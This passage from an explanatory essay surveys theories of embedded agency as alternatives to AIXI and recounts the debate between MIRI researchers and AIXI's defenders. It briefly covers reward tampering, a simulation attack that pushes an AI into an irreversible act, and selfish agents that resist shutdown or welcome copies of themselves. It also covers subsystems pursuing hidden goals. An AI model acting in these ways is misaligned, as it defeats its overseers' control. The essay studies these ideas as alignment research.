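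Destruction is a partial exception. The special symbol represents the end of everything, which is what Bensinger disliked about programs that halt. An agent still can't learn from its own death, but it might learn from a twin's. If an anvil crushes the twin and the twin stops acting, then in a universe where one law covers both robots, an anvil would stop the agent's actions too. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given, so they can't apply such a law to those actions. The convergence theorem can't show how much weight the agent would give that universe, because it assumes that the game never ends.

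## Theories that look for the agent inside the world model

In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is still a program that outputs the agent's own history. Two other theories start with a description of the whole world that is not from anyone's point of view. In both, the agent knows its own program and works out where in that world the program affects what happens.

### Decisions as mathematical facts

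The older theory is updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. Dai starts from the premise that mathematical facts have physical consequences. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anyone who knows this can predict that a computer searching for such numbers will never find any, whatever the computer is made of. An algorithm's output on a given input is also a mathematical fact, so an agent can ask what would follow, in every world it cares about, if its own algorithm gave a certain output.

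In simplified form, the agent chooses

$$f^{*}=\arg\max_{f}\sum_{W} w(W)\;u(W\mid S=f)$$

Here $S$ is the agent's algorithm, and $f$ is a map that gives an output for every possible input. The weight of world $W$ is $w(W)$, and $u(W\mid S=f)$ is how good that world would be, by the agent's goals, if $S$ followed $f$. The agent is updateless because it never revises the weights. It chooses the whole map at once, then gives the output that the map assigns to what it observes.

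UDT is meant to make bridge hypotheses, the revisable beliefs that link physical events to an agent's experiences, unnecessary. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, admitted that they are "extremely awkward". Designers would have to draw a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses, and they might penalize complexity too heavily on one side of it. UDT has only one kind of hypothesis. A commenter on Bensinger's series compared the agent's reasoning to a search for provable statements of the form "if my algorithm has this map, then this world has that value". If the world contains a processor that computes $S$ and a motor connected to it, the agent can derive the movement of an arm from the output of $S$ without a rule linking the transistors to its experiences. The dependence doesn't have to be exact copying, since a machine that prints only the first bit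 of $S$'s output also depends on $S$.

### The anvil and the radioactive room

Unlike the later choices in AIXI's formula, a later entry in UDT's map matters only if something in the world still computes it. Suppose a robot wants clean rooms, has ten left to clean and can clean one an hour. If it begins by dropping an anvil on its processor, nothing computes $S$ afterwards, so the later entries in the map have no effect and no rooms get cleaned. If it leaves the anvil alone, it cleans all ten. The robot can work this out without a concept of death or a reward signal.

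Another commenter made the same argument in general terms and added that such an agent could also see a reason to improve itself. If it built a faster version of itself, more of the world would depend on its later outputs.

The robot must still give enough weight to worlds in which anvils break processors, and UDT doesn't guarantee that it will.

UDT also does better than AIXI with the cleaning robot in the radioactive room. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to a world where its control is reliable and one where radiation interferes. Suppose also that its map begins with a shift of careful work in that room. In the reliable world, this map never leads to smashed equipment, so the robot's response to seeing smashed equipment matters only in the world with radiation. There, the radioactive room earns 0.5 per shift on average and the clean room earns 0.6. The best map therefore sends the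 robot to the clean room after it sees smashed equipment, whereas AIXI would return to the radioactive room.

### Had Dai already solved the problem?

In 2014, while Bensinger was still writing his series, Dai asked whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time on a problem that others had already solved. Dai saw finding one's own algorithm in the physical world as a case of a more general task, judging which computations a physical system carries out. An agent faces the same task when it wonders whether a computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem. Dai saw no need for a special theory of agents and their experiences, because any generally intelligent system must be able to make such judgments.

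Yudkowsky agreed that UDT might explain part of how to write bridging laws but listed several things it left open:

- which prior to use over possible worlds;
- how to identify the processes in a world that are computationally equivalent to oneself;
- how to reason with a model much smaller than the world, without simulating every atom;
- how an agent made of parts should modify itself.

He also pointed out that UDT relies on a "math intuition module" to work out what would follow from each possible output, and that nobody had one.

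Dai conceded that the prior was an unsolved problem and hoped that a good theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out) would lead to answers about small models and self-reference. Yudkowsky found this as suspicious as expecting the development of probability theory to lead to the one correct prior.

They also disagreed about sensors. Dai proposed a pre-processor that would encode sensory data digitally and pass it to UDT, and saw no need to handle agents without such a boundary. Yudkowsky asked what happens when the agent adds a new sensor, since its map has no entries for the new data. The agent could build a successor with a larger map, but it would then need grounds for trusting the successor. This is difficult for an agent that relies on proofs because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that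 whatever it proves is true. An agent with bridge hypotheses might instead begin to treat new events in its memory as observations. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one because Dai's pre-processor keeps the input half of AIXI's fixed channel, even though UDT drops the assumption that nothing overwrites the policy.

The dispute was partly about what counts as "solved". Dai counted a problem as solved once someone had reduced it to another that researchers must solve anyway. Yudkowsky replied that UDT had possibly reduced one aspect of one aspect of a large problem to an unsolved problem. Bensinger thought that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or gives some insight into the original. He wanted concrete cases in which UDT agents do better than AIXI, because such cases would show that AIXI's problem has a formal solution.

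The anvil and the radioactive room are such cases, but both assume that the robot can tell which parts of a world depend on $S$. *Naturalized induction* describes the obstacle as a mismatch between "mental stuff", such as numbers and strings, and the atoms of a physical model. A world of rocks clearly contains no agents, but it is hard to give a rule that decides whether any given world contains one.

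### A theory with such a rule

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a rule and offered their theory as a formal account of naturalized induction. Kosoy was then a research associate at MIRI. Appel, who writes as Diffractor, suggested the example of the swimmer and the two islands.

Kosoy and Appel's main complaint about AIXI concerns simplicity. The laws of physics may be short, but AIXI can use them only together with a routine that turns, say, quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. They think this routine is probably longer than the laws themselves. AIXI's prior also favours events that are simple from its own point of view. For example, a towel thrown over the camera turns every pixel black. Cyan was right that special treatment for AIXI's hardware takes extra code, but a program in which the strength of electromagnetism changes whenever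 all the pixels are black needs very little, so AIXI has to give that possibility significant weight.

One could reply that Solomonoff induction learns a thousand-bit routine after about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent that has to act may make far more mistakes. If it must guess a 20-bit password and finds out only whether each guess was right, it may need about a million attempts.

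Kosoy argues, following Christiano, that long output routines can also make simulations too credible. Intelligent beings in another universe might simulate an AI's surroundings and write the results somewhere that is easy to specify in their own physics. If this shortens the routine by 100 bits, the AI gives the simulation $2^{100}$ times as much initial weight. The simulators could then use one false prediction to make the AI do something irreversible. Kosoy and Appel's agents can still face such attacks, but the attackers no longer gain weight from a shorter output routine.

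### Beliefs as sets of distributions

An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. Kosoy explained the advantage in an interview with Daniel Filan, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Suppose the even bits of a sequence follow a pattern, while the odd bits behave in a way the agent has never considered. A Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, when two-thirds of them are 0, can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can include every possible behaviour of the odd bits in its set and still learn the pattern.

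Kosoy thinks an agent inside its world needs this, because the agent can't completely describe something larger than itself. Reflective oracles address the same problem by enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the truth, whereas Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis leave some things undetermined.

### Which programs does a universe run?

Each of their hypotheses is a joint belief about physics and computation. The physical part is a set of possible states or histories of the universe, which different hypotheses may describe in different terms. The computational part assigns an output to every program. Most possible assignments are wrong, such as one in which a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 16, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation can't rule them out. The hypothesis also connects the two parts. In one hypothesis, for example, the number on a calculator's display may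 be whatever the multiplication program outputs.

A mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses these connections to determine which programs the universe runs. Informally, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different.

Kosoy's example is an agent that may see a red room and then has to raise its left or right hand. Let the program be the agent's own code with "red room" as its input, and suppose that there is a 20% chance that the robot is switched off:

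| What happens in the physical world | Probability if the program outputs "left" | Probability if it outputs "right" | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot raises its left hand | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot raises its right hand | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The robot doesn't move | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Write $\phi_{\text{left}}$ and $\phi_{\text{right}}$ for the two columns of probabilities. The distance between them is

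$$d=\tfrac12\sum_{x}\big|\phi_{\text{left}}(x)-\phi_{\text{right}}(x)\big|=\tfrac12(0.8+0.8+0)=0.8$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that, when the agent is completely uncertain about the output, the probability that the program is not running is at most $1-d$, or 0.2. The hypothesis therefore implies, without any rule about cameras or experiences, that the agent will see a red room with probability at least 0.8. If the universe contained no red room, the two columns would be identical, $d$ would be 0, and the agent would have no reason to expect to see one.

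The method depends on beliefs being sets. An agent that already knows a program's output has no other output to compare it with. With ordinary probability distributions, nearly every program would count as running all the time.

In this theory, the number of machines running the program makes no difference. Copies with the same history are a single case, though the universe may also run the program with different inputs. Kosoy doubts that copies can be counted at all. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is one copy or two.

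### Goals about computations

The agent tries to minimize a loss that depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent's loss depends on its own program, so it might want the universe to run that program with an input that describes a pleasant bath. An agent that wants paperclips needs a loss that depends on programs that simulate a world with paperclips in it, so simulated paperclips are as good to it as real ones. Many people would reject that as an account of what they value, but it answers Houshalter's question about how a utility function could apply to arbitrary models of the world, because the programs are the same in every hypothesis even though the physics may differ.

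To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows that policy and finds the worst expected loss. In UDT, this supposition covers every possible input, including false memories that someone might give to a copy of the agent. Kosoy and Appel reject this because an agent that takes responsibility for such copies can't trust its own memory, and without that trust nobody can guarantee that it will learn. Wyeth makes a related argument in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that consistency, as a standard of rationality, can conflict with learning in extreme cases.

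Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the supposition only to real histories. A history counts as real if the universe ran the agent's program at every earlier stage and the program chose the actions the history records. The agent treats its behaviour after any other history as outside its control.

Under this rule, once radiation has made the cleaning robot smash something, the robot's history is no longer real in the required sense, because it contains an action that the robot's program did not choose. The theory then doesn't distinguish between good and bad responses to that history. The robot can stay out of the room if it gives enough weight to radiation beforehand, but the theory doesn't specify how it should learn from the accident. Reconstructing the chosen actions, as hardened AIXI does, might solve this problem.

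### The monotonicity restriction

The original bridge transform can show that a universe runs a program but can't rule it out, because a more detailed description of the physics might reveal the program running. Kosoy imagines, for example, an unknown structure beneath quantum fields that encodes suffering people. It is therefore pointless for an agent that judges policies by the worst case to want a program not to run, because in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does.

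The loss must therefore never increase when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. If a selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one, its loss $L$ has to satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red only})\ge L(\text{both})$$

and the same with green in place of red. However unpleasant the red room is, seeing it can't be worse than seeing nothing.

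For a selfish agent, death is then the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse by its own standards. Kosoy and Appel note that the principle would make a selfish agent harder to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle excludes ordinary human preferences.

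Kosoy and Appel were unsure how to respond. They thought it most plausible that people are not perfect physicalists. They also suggested that no agent can be certain that death is the end, so a small probability of an afterlife would make death better than the worst case. Finally, they considered accepting the odd consequences.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which Marcus Ogren wrote using mathematics by Kosoy, removes the restriction. It introduces a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the cases where the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows. An agent can then be confident that a program is not running and can prefer that it not run.

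The drawback appears when the agent knows very little. Suppose it has no idea whether a program outputs 1 or 2, or whether the output affects anything physical. It should allow that the universe might be running the program, but the conservative transform makes it certain that the universe is not. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform makes it certain that the universe is running the program, a possibility it had previously excluded. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021, called it a "cheap" escape, and expected it to harm learning in some way.

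Nobody can yet tell whether it does, because the theory has no theorems about how well its agents learn. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work contained no proved bounds on an agent's loss, and Ogren describes the missing learning theory as the biggest remaining hole. He adds that formal guarantees will require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. Such guarantees would not cover lasting damage from Soares's cosmic ray.

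### Where does "I" enter the model?

Unlike these theories, AIXI can't represent which of the two identical robots in the laboratory its thinking happens in.

| | What a hypothesis describes | Where "I" enters |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The percepts that follow from given actions | Outside the hypothesis, as the source of the actions and the receiver of the percepts |
| UDT | A whole world | Wherever the world depends on the agent's algorithm |
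| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | A physical universe and the outputs of programs | Wherever the universe runs the agent's program, with whatever input it receives there |

Under both alternatives, "I" refers to a program. If both robots run it, the agent is in both processors and has no further fact to discover about which one is doing the thinking. If the cameras show different things, the program runs with two different inputs, and each robot acts on the output for its own input. Both theories remove the boundary around the agent's hardware, but they still treat the agent as something that turns inputs into outputs, and Kosoy and Appel fix the sets of possible actions and observations in advance.

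An agent can find itself this way only if a finite program computes it, and no finite program computes AIXI. Kosoy and Appel conclude that AIXI can't simply learn to be a physicalist from experience, because the hypothesis it would need refers to its own source code. Kosoy later described a possible exception. If AIXI could use a computer with a halting oracle, a short program on that computer could implement AIXI, and the hypothesis could refer to that program.

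The same requirement prevents Kosoy and Appel from defining a "physicalist AIXI" that is better than every other agent. They measure an agent's intelligence by how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well, and this measure applies only to agents with source code. They expect they can prove that such agents can reach any finite score, but they see no obvious way to define an agent with the highest score.

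## How the criticism became a research programme, and what each side conceded

Updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism belong to a line of research that grew out of scattered objections to AIXI, each to a different assumption. The objections began on mailing lists about twelve years before Bensinger and Soares wrote their essays.

### Objections before 2014

In April 2002, Hutter described his theory on a mailing list and invited discussion. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, replied the next day with an objection to AIXI's goal. In Hutter's framework the environment hands out the rewards, so the designers have to write what they want into the environment. Unless the part of the environment that judges the agent is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways to get rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do. Dai added that assuming a clever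 enough judge only moves the problem elsewhere.

Dai wanted the agent to do the evaluating itself, with goals that could concern the internal state of the environment. Otherwise, Dai argued, the theory could not explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. Dai expected this to be very difficult, because there was hardly any theory about the internal states of arbitrary algorithms. Jimrandomh made much the same proposal twelve years later, and Houshalter raised the same kind of difficulty in reply.

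Dai later recalled that Hutter had not responded. But according to a commenter on LessWrong, Hutter said at a 2010 conference that he could prove AIXI would refrain from reward tampering in some cases, but not in all.

Yudkowsky's early objection was about copies. In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, he said he had a fair, physically possible challenge that AIXItl would fail, although rational thinking could solve it and success would be measured by reward alone. Shane Legg, who later helped devise the Legg-Hutter measure, guessed that the challenge involved Gödel-like statements, which are true but unprovable within a given formal system. Yudkowsky said it did not. He expected AIXItl to do far better than people at judging such statements, because if an examiner punished it for wrong answers, it would learn by induction whatever procedure the examiner used to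 decide which were true.

Yudkowsky's own example was a prisoner's dilemma. As LessWrong readers later summarized the argument, AIXItl would defect even against its mirror image because it would not recognize the symmetry. One reader complained that Yudkowsky judged minds by cherry-picked games, since for every game that favours some feature of an agent, another penalizes it. Another answered that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. A single fair game is enough to refute a claim that AIXItl beats every agent with the same limits, so the complaint would matter only if Yudkowsky had been ranking agents in general. It is less certain that this game refutes the claim, because Meulemans and colleagues showed that a dualist agent with a suitable prior can learn to cooperate with its twin.

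Yudkowsky made the remark about the anvil in 2008, in reply to someone who had written that people could build a working AI from AIXItl with enough computing time. He made two other objections in the same comment. One was that a world with enough computing power to run AIXItl would also contain other programs of similar size, which AIXItl could not model. The other was that AIXItl relied on what he called a magical part, the theorem prover that checks that no program predicts more reward than it obtains.

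Wyeth later answered both. AIXI's hypotheses can be probabilistic, so an approximation can treat whatever is too complicated to predict as partly random. The theorem prover is not magical, but it limits the claims one can make for AIXItl, because AIXItl outperforms only programs whose good performance it can prove. Wyeth believed, from memory, that AIXItl itself is not one of those programs.

The objection that AIXI assumes nothing will overwrite its policy was also in print before 2014. In their book chapter, Fox and Yampolskiy credit it to Daniel Dewey, who pointed out in 2011 that AIXI, by definition, keeps choosing the best action up to its horizon even if the machine will predictably be destroyed before then. But nobody had yet assembled the full case. When a LessWrong reader asked in 2011 whether Yudkowsky had ever posted his planned critique of AIXI, the answer was a link to the 2003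 mailing list.

### From complaint to research agenda

Bensinger's 2014 essays supplied the missing critique without being hostile to AIXI. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he credited it with adding "quite a bit of rigor and precision" to the discussion of general intelligence. Yudkowsky had shown similar respect for formal theories on the mailing list, where he complained that people with intuitive theories of AI can dismiss any flaw someone points out.

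Soares had a more practical purpose. Some of the researchers he hoped to work with found AIXI interesting, and he wrote the essay to show them specific problems on which they could collaborate. He told one commenter that he spent little time thinking about AIXI himself, and usually said it was not ideal and moved on. He and Fallenstein were looking for toy models, simplified formal settings for studying safe and powerful AI before anyone knew how to build it. AIXI did not suit them because they wanted to study agents that modify themselves.

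Some readers were unconvinced there was a problem. One suspected MIRI of groupthink, noting that it selected people who already shared its unusual beliefs and that no independent academics in the field had recognized its technical work. This reader advised MIRI to submit its arguments to journals and conferences, where referees would probably settle the matter. MIRI's researchers did present papers, including the one on space-time embedded agents, at academic conferences.

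In his 2015 paper on realistic world-models, Soares restated the criticism as two open problems. The induction problem is how an agent should use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. The interaction problem is how an agent should learn to achieve complex goals in such a universe. Solomonoff and Hutter had solved the corresponding problems for a reasoner outside the world. A theory could now be judged on Soares's two problems without reference to AIXI.

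### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published online in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, gave the programme its name and its best-known illustration. In it, Alexei plays a video game, and writers often compare AIXI to him. He can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He is intelligent enough to hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and only needs to find out which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him.

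Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is part of that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. Her mind is smaller than the world, so she can't store even one complete hypothesis about it. Bayesian reasoning rules out false hypotheses until the true one stands out, so it doesn't help Emmy, who could never have held the true one. She can also redesign herself, perhaps badly, and parts of her mind may work against her.

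AIXI is a theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory of Emmy, and they list four features that such a theory must handle. Each feature suggests an area of research:

| Feature of an embedded agent | Area of research | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| It has no well-defined input and output channels | Decision theory | How to compare actions when the choice is itself part of the world |
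| It is smaller than its environment | Embedded world-models | How to learn when the true world is too big to be among one's hypotheses |
| It can reason about itself and improve itself | Robust delegation | How to create a more intelligent successor that will not turn its intelligence against one's goals |
| It is made of parts similar to those of its environment | Subsystem alignment | How to keep one's own parts from working against each other |

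The features are connected. An agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where its outputs enter the world.

In robust delegation, the first agent has power over its successor because it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor also has power because it is far more intelligent. The successor has to learn the goals of a creator that is easy to manipulate and may describe the world in the wrong terms.

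Subsystem alignment concerns a similar conflict within one agent. Suppose an agent that wants to save the world creates a helper whose only goal is to make money. The helper may propose plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world. The agent might also create such a helper by accident, since a search through a large enough set of possible programs can find some with goals of their own.

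### An agent that takes the smaller banknote

The five-and-ten problem, as Demski and Garrabrant call it, is a precise example of the decision problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note. It knows its own program and that of its small universe, which pays whatever the agent takes. Before choosing, the agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$". If it finds one with $x > y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

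This looks safe, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the \$5. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get nothing". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. The agent will find a proof of this kind and take the \$5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the universe pays \$5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
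4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
5. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$.
6. The agent therefore proves $P$ and takes the \$5.

More thinking time doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's belief about the \$10 makes it refuse the \$10, and the refusal makes the belief true. Using probabilities leads to a more severe form of the problem that broke Wyeth's self-trust theorem. An agent that is certain it won't take the \$10 gives that action a probability of 0, so calculating the expected result of taking it requires dividing 0 by 0.

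AIXI would take the \$10 once it had learned the rules, because it doesn't predict its own actions. On this problem, the dualism that MIRI's researchers criticized works better than their simplest replacement. So the example counts against giving an agent knowledge of its own program without also giving it a way to consider actions it won't take.

### How far the programme outgrew AIXI

The first two areas of research grew directly out of complaints about AIXI. The others go well beyond those complaints, since an agent with unlimited computing power needs no successor and no helpers. Repairing every fault Bensinger found in AIXI would therefore still leave most of the programme to do. Reflective AIXI, for instance, can hold an exact hypothesis about a world that contains another agent as powerful as itself, but this does little to show how Emmy could learn when no exact hypothesis fits in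 her head.

Wyeth remarks that MIRI's researchers "are setting a very high bar here", because a rigorous theory of embedded agency would be a theory of how to design a superintelligent machine. Wyeth thinks it would have to solve nearly everything except alignment, the problem of giving the machine the right goals. If anything, the bar is even higher, because Demski and Garrabrant's open problems include how a successor can learn its creator's values and how to build one that accepts correction, which are both alignment problems.

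In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Wyeth counts the current MIRI, but not the early MIRI, among those who want to delay self-improving AI. Several of the newer attempts at a theory have come from outside the institute. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, supported Wyeth's work, and most of Meulemans's co-authors are at Google.

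Wyeth regrets that most researchers who took up the problem dropped AIXI and built separate mathematical tools, though Kosoy's research agenda may be an exception. When complexity theorists find that a method can't solve a problem, they often prove exactly why, and the proof becomes a result itself. Wyeth wanted critics to treat AIXI's failures the same way, because knowing exactly where the best available theory fails might show when self-improving AI can and can't arise.

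### What the critics granted

Statements by critics that look like retreats need sorting, because some of them only restate a position or say what would refute it.

In the discussion of his 2014 essay, Bensinger told Cyan that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death, but he did not say that AIXI would do so. The later work of Martin and colleagues would probably not have satisfied him, since he rejected halting programs as a picture of death.

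Bensinger clarified and narrowed his position in another reply to Cyan. The dialogue says of AIXI's dependence on its own hardware that "the notion isn't even in its hypothesis space". In the comments, Bensinger agreed that AIXI's hypotheses include experts on AIXI who could advise it to behave like a naturalist, but he wrote that these hypotheses seemed unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability. He still held that the indexical hypothesis was missing altogether. But on the practical question of whether AIXI could get good advice about anvils, he now objected that the useful hypotheses had too little weight, which is harder to prove but easier to test than the claim that they are missing.

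Soares made his best-known qualification in reply to Cyan, who had objected to the claim that an agent using Solomonoff's rule for updating beliefs could never learn certain facts about its own hardware. Soares answered that he had not claimed this. He saw nothing wrong with the updating rule, which is Bayes' rule. He called his concern a "priors problem", meaning he doubted whether simplicity was the right basis for an agent's initial beliefs. Cyan then quoted an earlier post in which Soares had written that such an agent could not understand heat causing errors in its memory. Soares said he stood by that statement.

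His one substantive concession was that no reasoner inside the universe can have a perfect model of it, that expecting one would be unreasonable, and that Solomonoff induction carried out inside the universe would yield one of the best computable approximations available. He thereby gave up any demand for a perfect embedded predictor. The concession does not affect his argument that AIXI is not an ideal agent, which rests on games where something besides the agent's outputs matters.

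A commenter in the same discussion made a clearer concession. This commenter had argued that every world in AIXI's hypothesis class has a Cartesian barrier, but later accepted that the class includes worlds like V_V's, in which a computable approximation takes over from AIXI. The commenter still thought it "overly generous" to call this self-identification, and saw no reason why AIXI would find such a world likely before it had modified itself. Both agreed that irreversible mistakes are a hard problem and not unique to AIXI, and V_V concluded that they did not really disagree.

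Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* that they set AIXI up as "a bit of a foil" but that it can also serve as inspiration, because it makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works. They value AIXI as an example of what a finished theory looks like, but they still think it is a theory of the wrong kind of agent.

### What the defenders granted

Cyan's change of mind was the most dramatic in the 2014 discussions, and the least stable. Cyan had found it hard to believe that MIRI's researchers had missed something obvious, but could not see what was wrong with the case for AIXI. Cyan was persuaded by the example of the simulated laboratory, in which the output wire still carries AIXI's choices after a laser has cut the processor in half, and thanked Soares for his patience.

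Cyan later reread an introduction to AIXI and began to doubt the concession. Cyan thought that each program might simulate the whole laboratory, including the hardware that runs AIXI, and that AIXI might then discard every plan whose next action differs from the one on the simulated output wire. In that case the laser would also end AIXI's simulated control. But the concession was correct, because nothing in Hutter's formula compares a planned action with a simulated wire.

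Wyeth has conceded more than any other defender. In January 2025, Wyeth published an essay claiming to rebut almost all criticisms of AIXI. Wyeth later added a note at the top calling that "a drastic overstatement" and saying that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. Wyeth also grants that Yudkowsky's anvil comment is probably true, since AIXI does assume that it is not part of its environment, but points out that being unable to guarantee that AIXI will protect itself does not prove that it will destroy itself.

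In July 2025, Wyeth discussed the attempt to predict actions and percepts together and wrote that "it seems MIRI had a point about this one". Wyeth then added that a reflective oracle completely solves the problem, so the concession covers joint AIXI and not every universal agent that predicts itself.

Wyeth, AIXI's leading advocate, also gives up a larger claim in the same essay. In January, Wyeth had accepted that Solomonoff induction is probably an unrealistic model of reasoning with limited resources, but had defended AIXI as a limit that real systems approach. By July, Wyeth no longer believed that the theory of AIXI could directly address reasoning with limited resources. That is the problem Emmy most needs to solve, because her world is much larger than her mind. Wyeth still expects that studying approximations of AIXI may help.

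One of the three anonymous specialists who commented on Bensinger's draft called it good philosophy and "way more thoughtful than the average critic of AIXI". The comment praises the discussion but doesn't accept its conclusion.

The evidence about Hutter is indirect. Wyeth and Hutter open their April 2025 paper with AIXI's "commonly asserted failures" as a model of embedded agency and try to prove that these failures occur. Co-writing it shows that Hutter takes the criticism seriously enough to test it, but the paper ends up defending his original design. In a comment on Bensinger's essay, Wyeth reported that Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, but warned that Hutter might answer the dialogue differently.

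## Whether embedded agents have an exact ideal theory

Anyone who calls AIXI's dualism a fatal flaw in it as an ideal assumes that a better ideal exists. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant hope for a theory of agents inside their world that is as clear as AIXI is for agents outside it, but there may not be one. If there isn't, AIXI would still fail in the cases its critics describe, but they couldn't fault it for falling short of an exact theory of embedded agents.

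### Momentum and evolutionary fitness

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. Ngo doubted this view and thought that MIRI's research relied on it. Ngo expected intelligence to be more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as useful to biologists, but to derive an organism's fitness from more basic traits, they would have to describe its whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

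According to Ngo, realists also find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, and that evidence determines one correct degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo did not count AIXI as the simple theory in question because it takes a brute-force approach, just as physics doesn't count as a simple theory of biology.

The essay grew out of an argument about morality. A friend told Ngo that contradictory preferences would break Ngo's thinking if it ran on a vastly larger brain. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind might still be a patchwork, and that there may be "no canonical way" to scale a person up. This challenges AIXI's defenders, who present it as the limit that real reasoners approach. By 2020, Ngo preferred to say that the core disagreement was about how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about from the limiting case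 of arbitrarily high intelligence.

One commenter replied that biologists do study evolution mathematically, and that fitness has a simple definition, the expected number of descendants. The commenter added that intelligence in general could have a simple theory even if brains are messy. Ngo answered that such a theory would yield only broad truths, such as that agents achieve less when others oppose them, and that these would not help with safety.

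Another commenter used the history of algorithms to argue that faster methods can be more complicated. The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices is simple and takes about $n^3$ steps. A method that takes about $n^{2.8}$ steps is more complicated, and one that takes about $n^{2.4}$ is far more so. The defender of simple theories replied that the problem is easy again if the running time only has to be some fixed power of $n$. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that a theory of embedded agents could be simple if it required only good performance, but not if it required the best program for a given machine.

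Demski doubted that much depended on the question, and suspected that even rejecting realism thoroughly would hardly change his view of MIRI-style research. Another researcher denied that there is one true rationality or decision theory, and worked on the subject because people are still confused about what these words describe. These are good reasons to study embedded agents, but they do not imply that studying them will lead to an exact theory.

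### Agents as coalitions

Ngo later left OpenAI and began looking for a theory of agency that would apply at every scale and treat an agent as a coalition of smaller, cooperating agents. He writes on *Richard Ngo*, his mentor page for the research training programme MATS, that existing frameworks poorly describe how agents model, merge with or threaten one another.

Wyeth objected that useful agents need not be coalitions. A basic chess program contains no smaller agents and keeps its goals separate from its model of the game. A direct approximation of AIXI has learned various games from scratch. Wyeth also expects a close coalition to behave like a single agent. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms that people easily mistake for a jellyfish.

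Ngo answered that coalitions and AIXI-like agents converge in the limit of optimality. The chess program Stockfish will make moves that violate every rule of thumb, because its calculations reach far enough ahead to show that they work. An agent that can't calculate that far ahead needs some part that can reject a clever plan on a hunch. Ngo expects AIXI to become relevant only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which Ngo places well beyond superintelligence. Ngo therefore accepts AIXI as a limit but denies that the limit explains much about agents that fall short of it.

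By 2026, the two had nearly swapped positions. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth argued that "confused" is probably the wrong word for what people don't know about agency, and compared agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution and thermodynamic limits, but rely on many different mechanisms. Ngo replied that the failures of the current theory, expected utility maximization, point to a much better theory yet to be found. Ngo agreed that this argument assumes there is a clean theory of agents with limited resources, which Wyeth saw no reason to expect.

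A third participant argued that a complete theory of limited agents should become a theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth answered that this shows only what a clean theory would be like if one existed. Ngo's reasoning has a similar gap, since a theory's failures can show that it is incomplete but not that its replacement will be simple. Wyeth has also grown less confident in the Bayesian approach behind AIXI and now doubts that an embedded agent in our universe ever has the true world among its hypotheses.

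### The best action, the best policy and the best agent

In the essay series *Meta-theory of rationality*, Wyeth asks how elegant people should expect algorithms for intelligence to be. *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* divides theories of rationality by what they try to find:

| What the theory looks for | What can affect the result | General solution, according to Wyeth |
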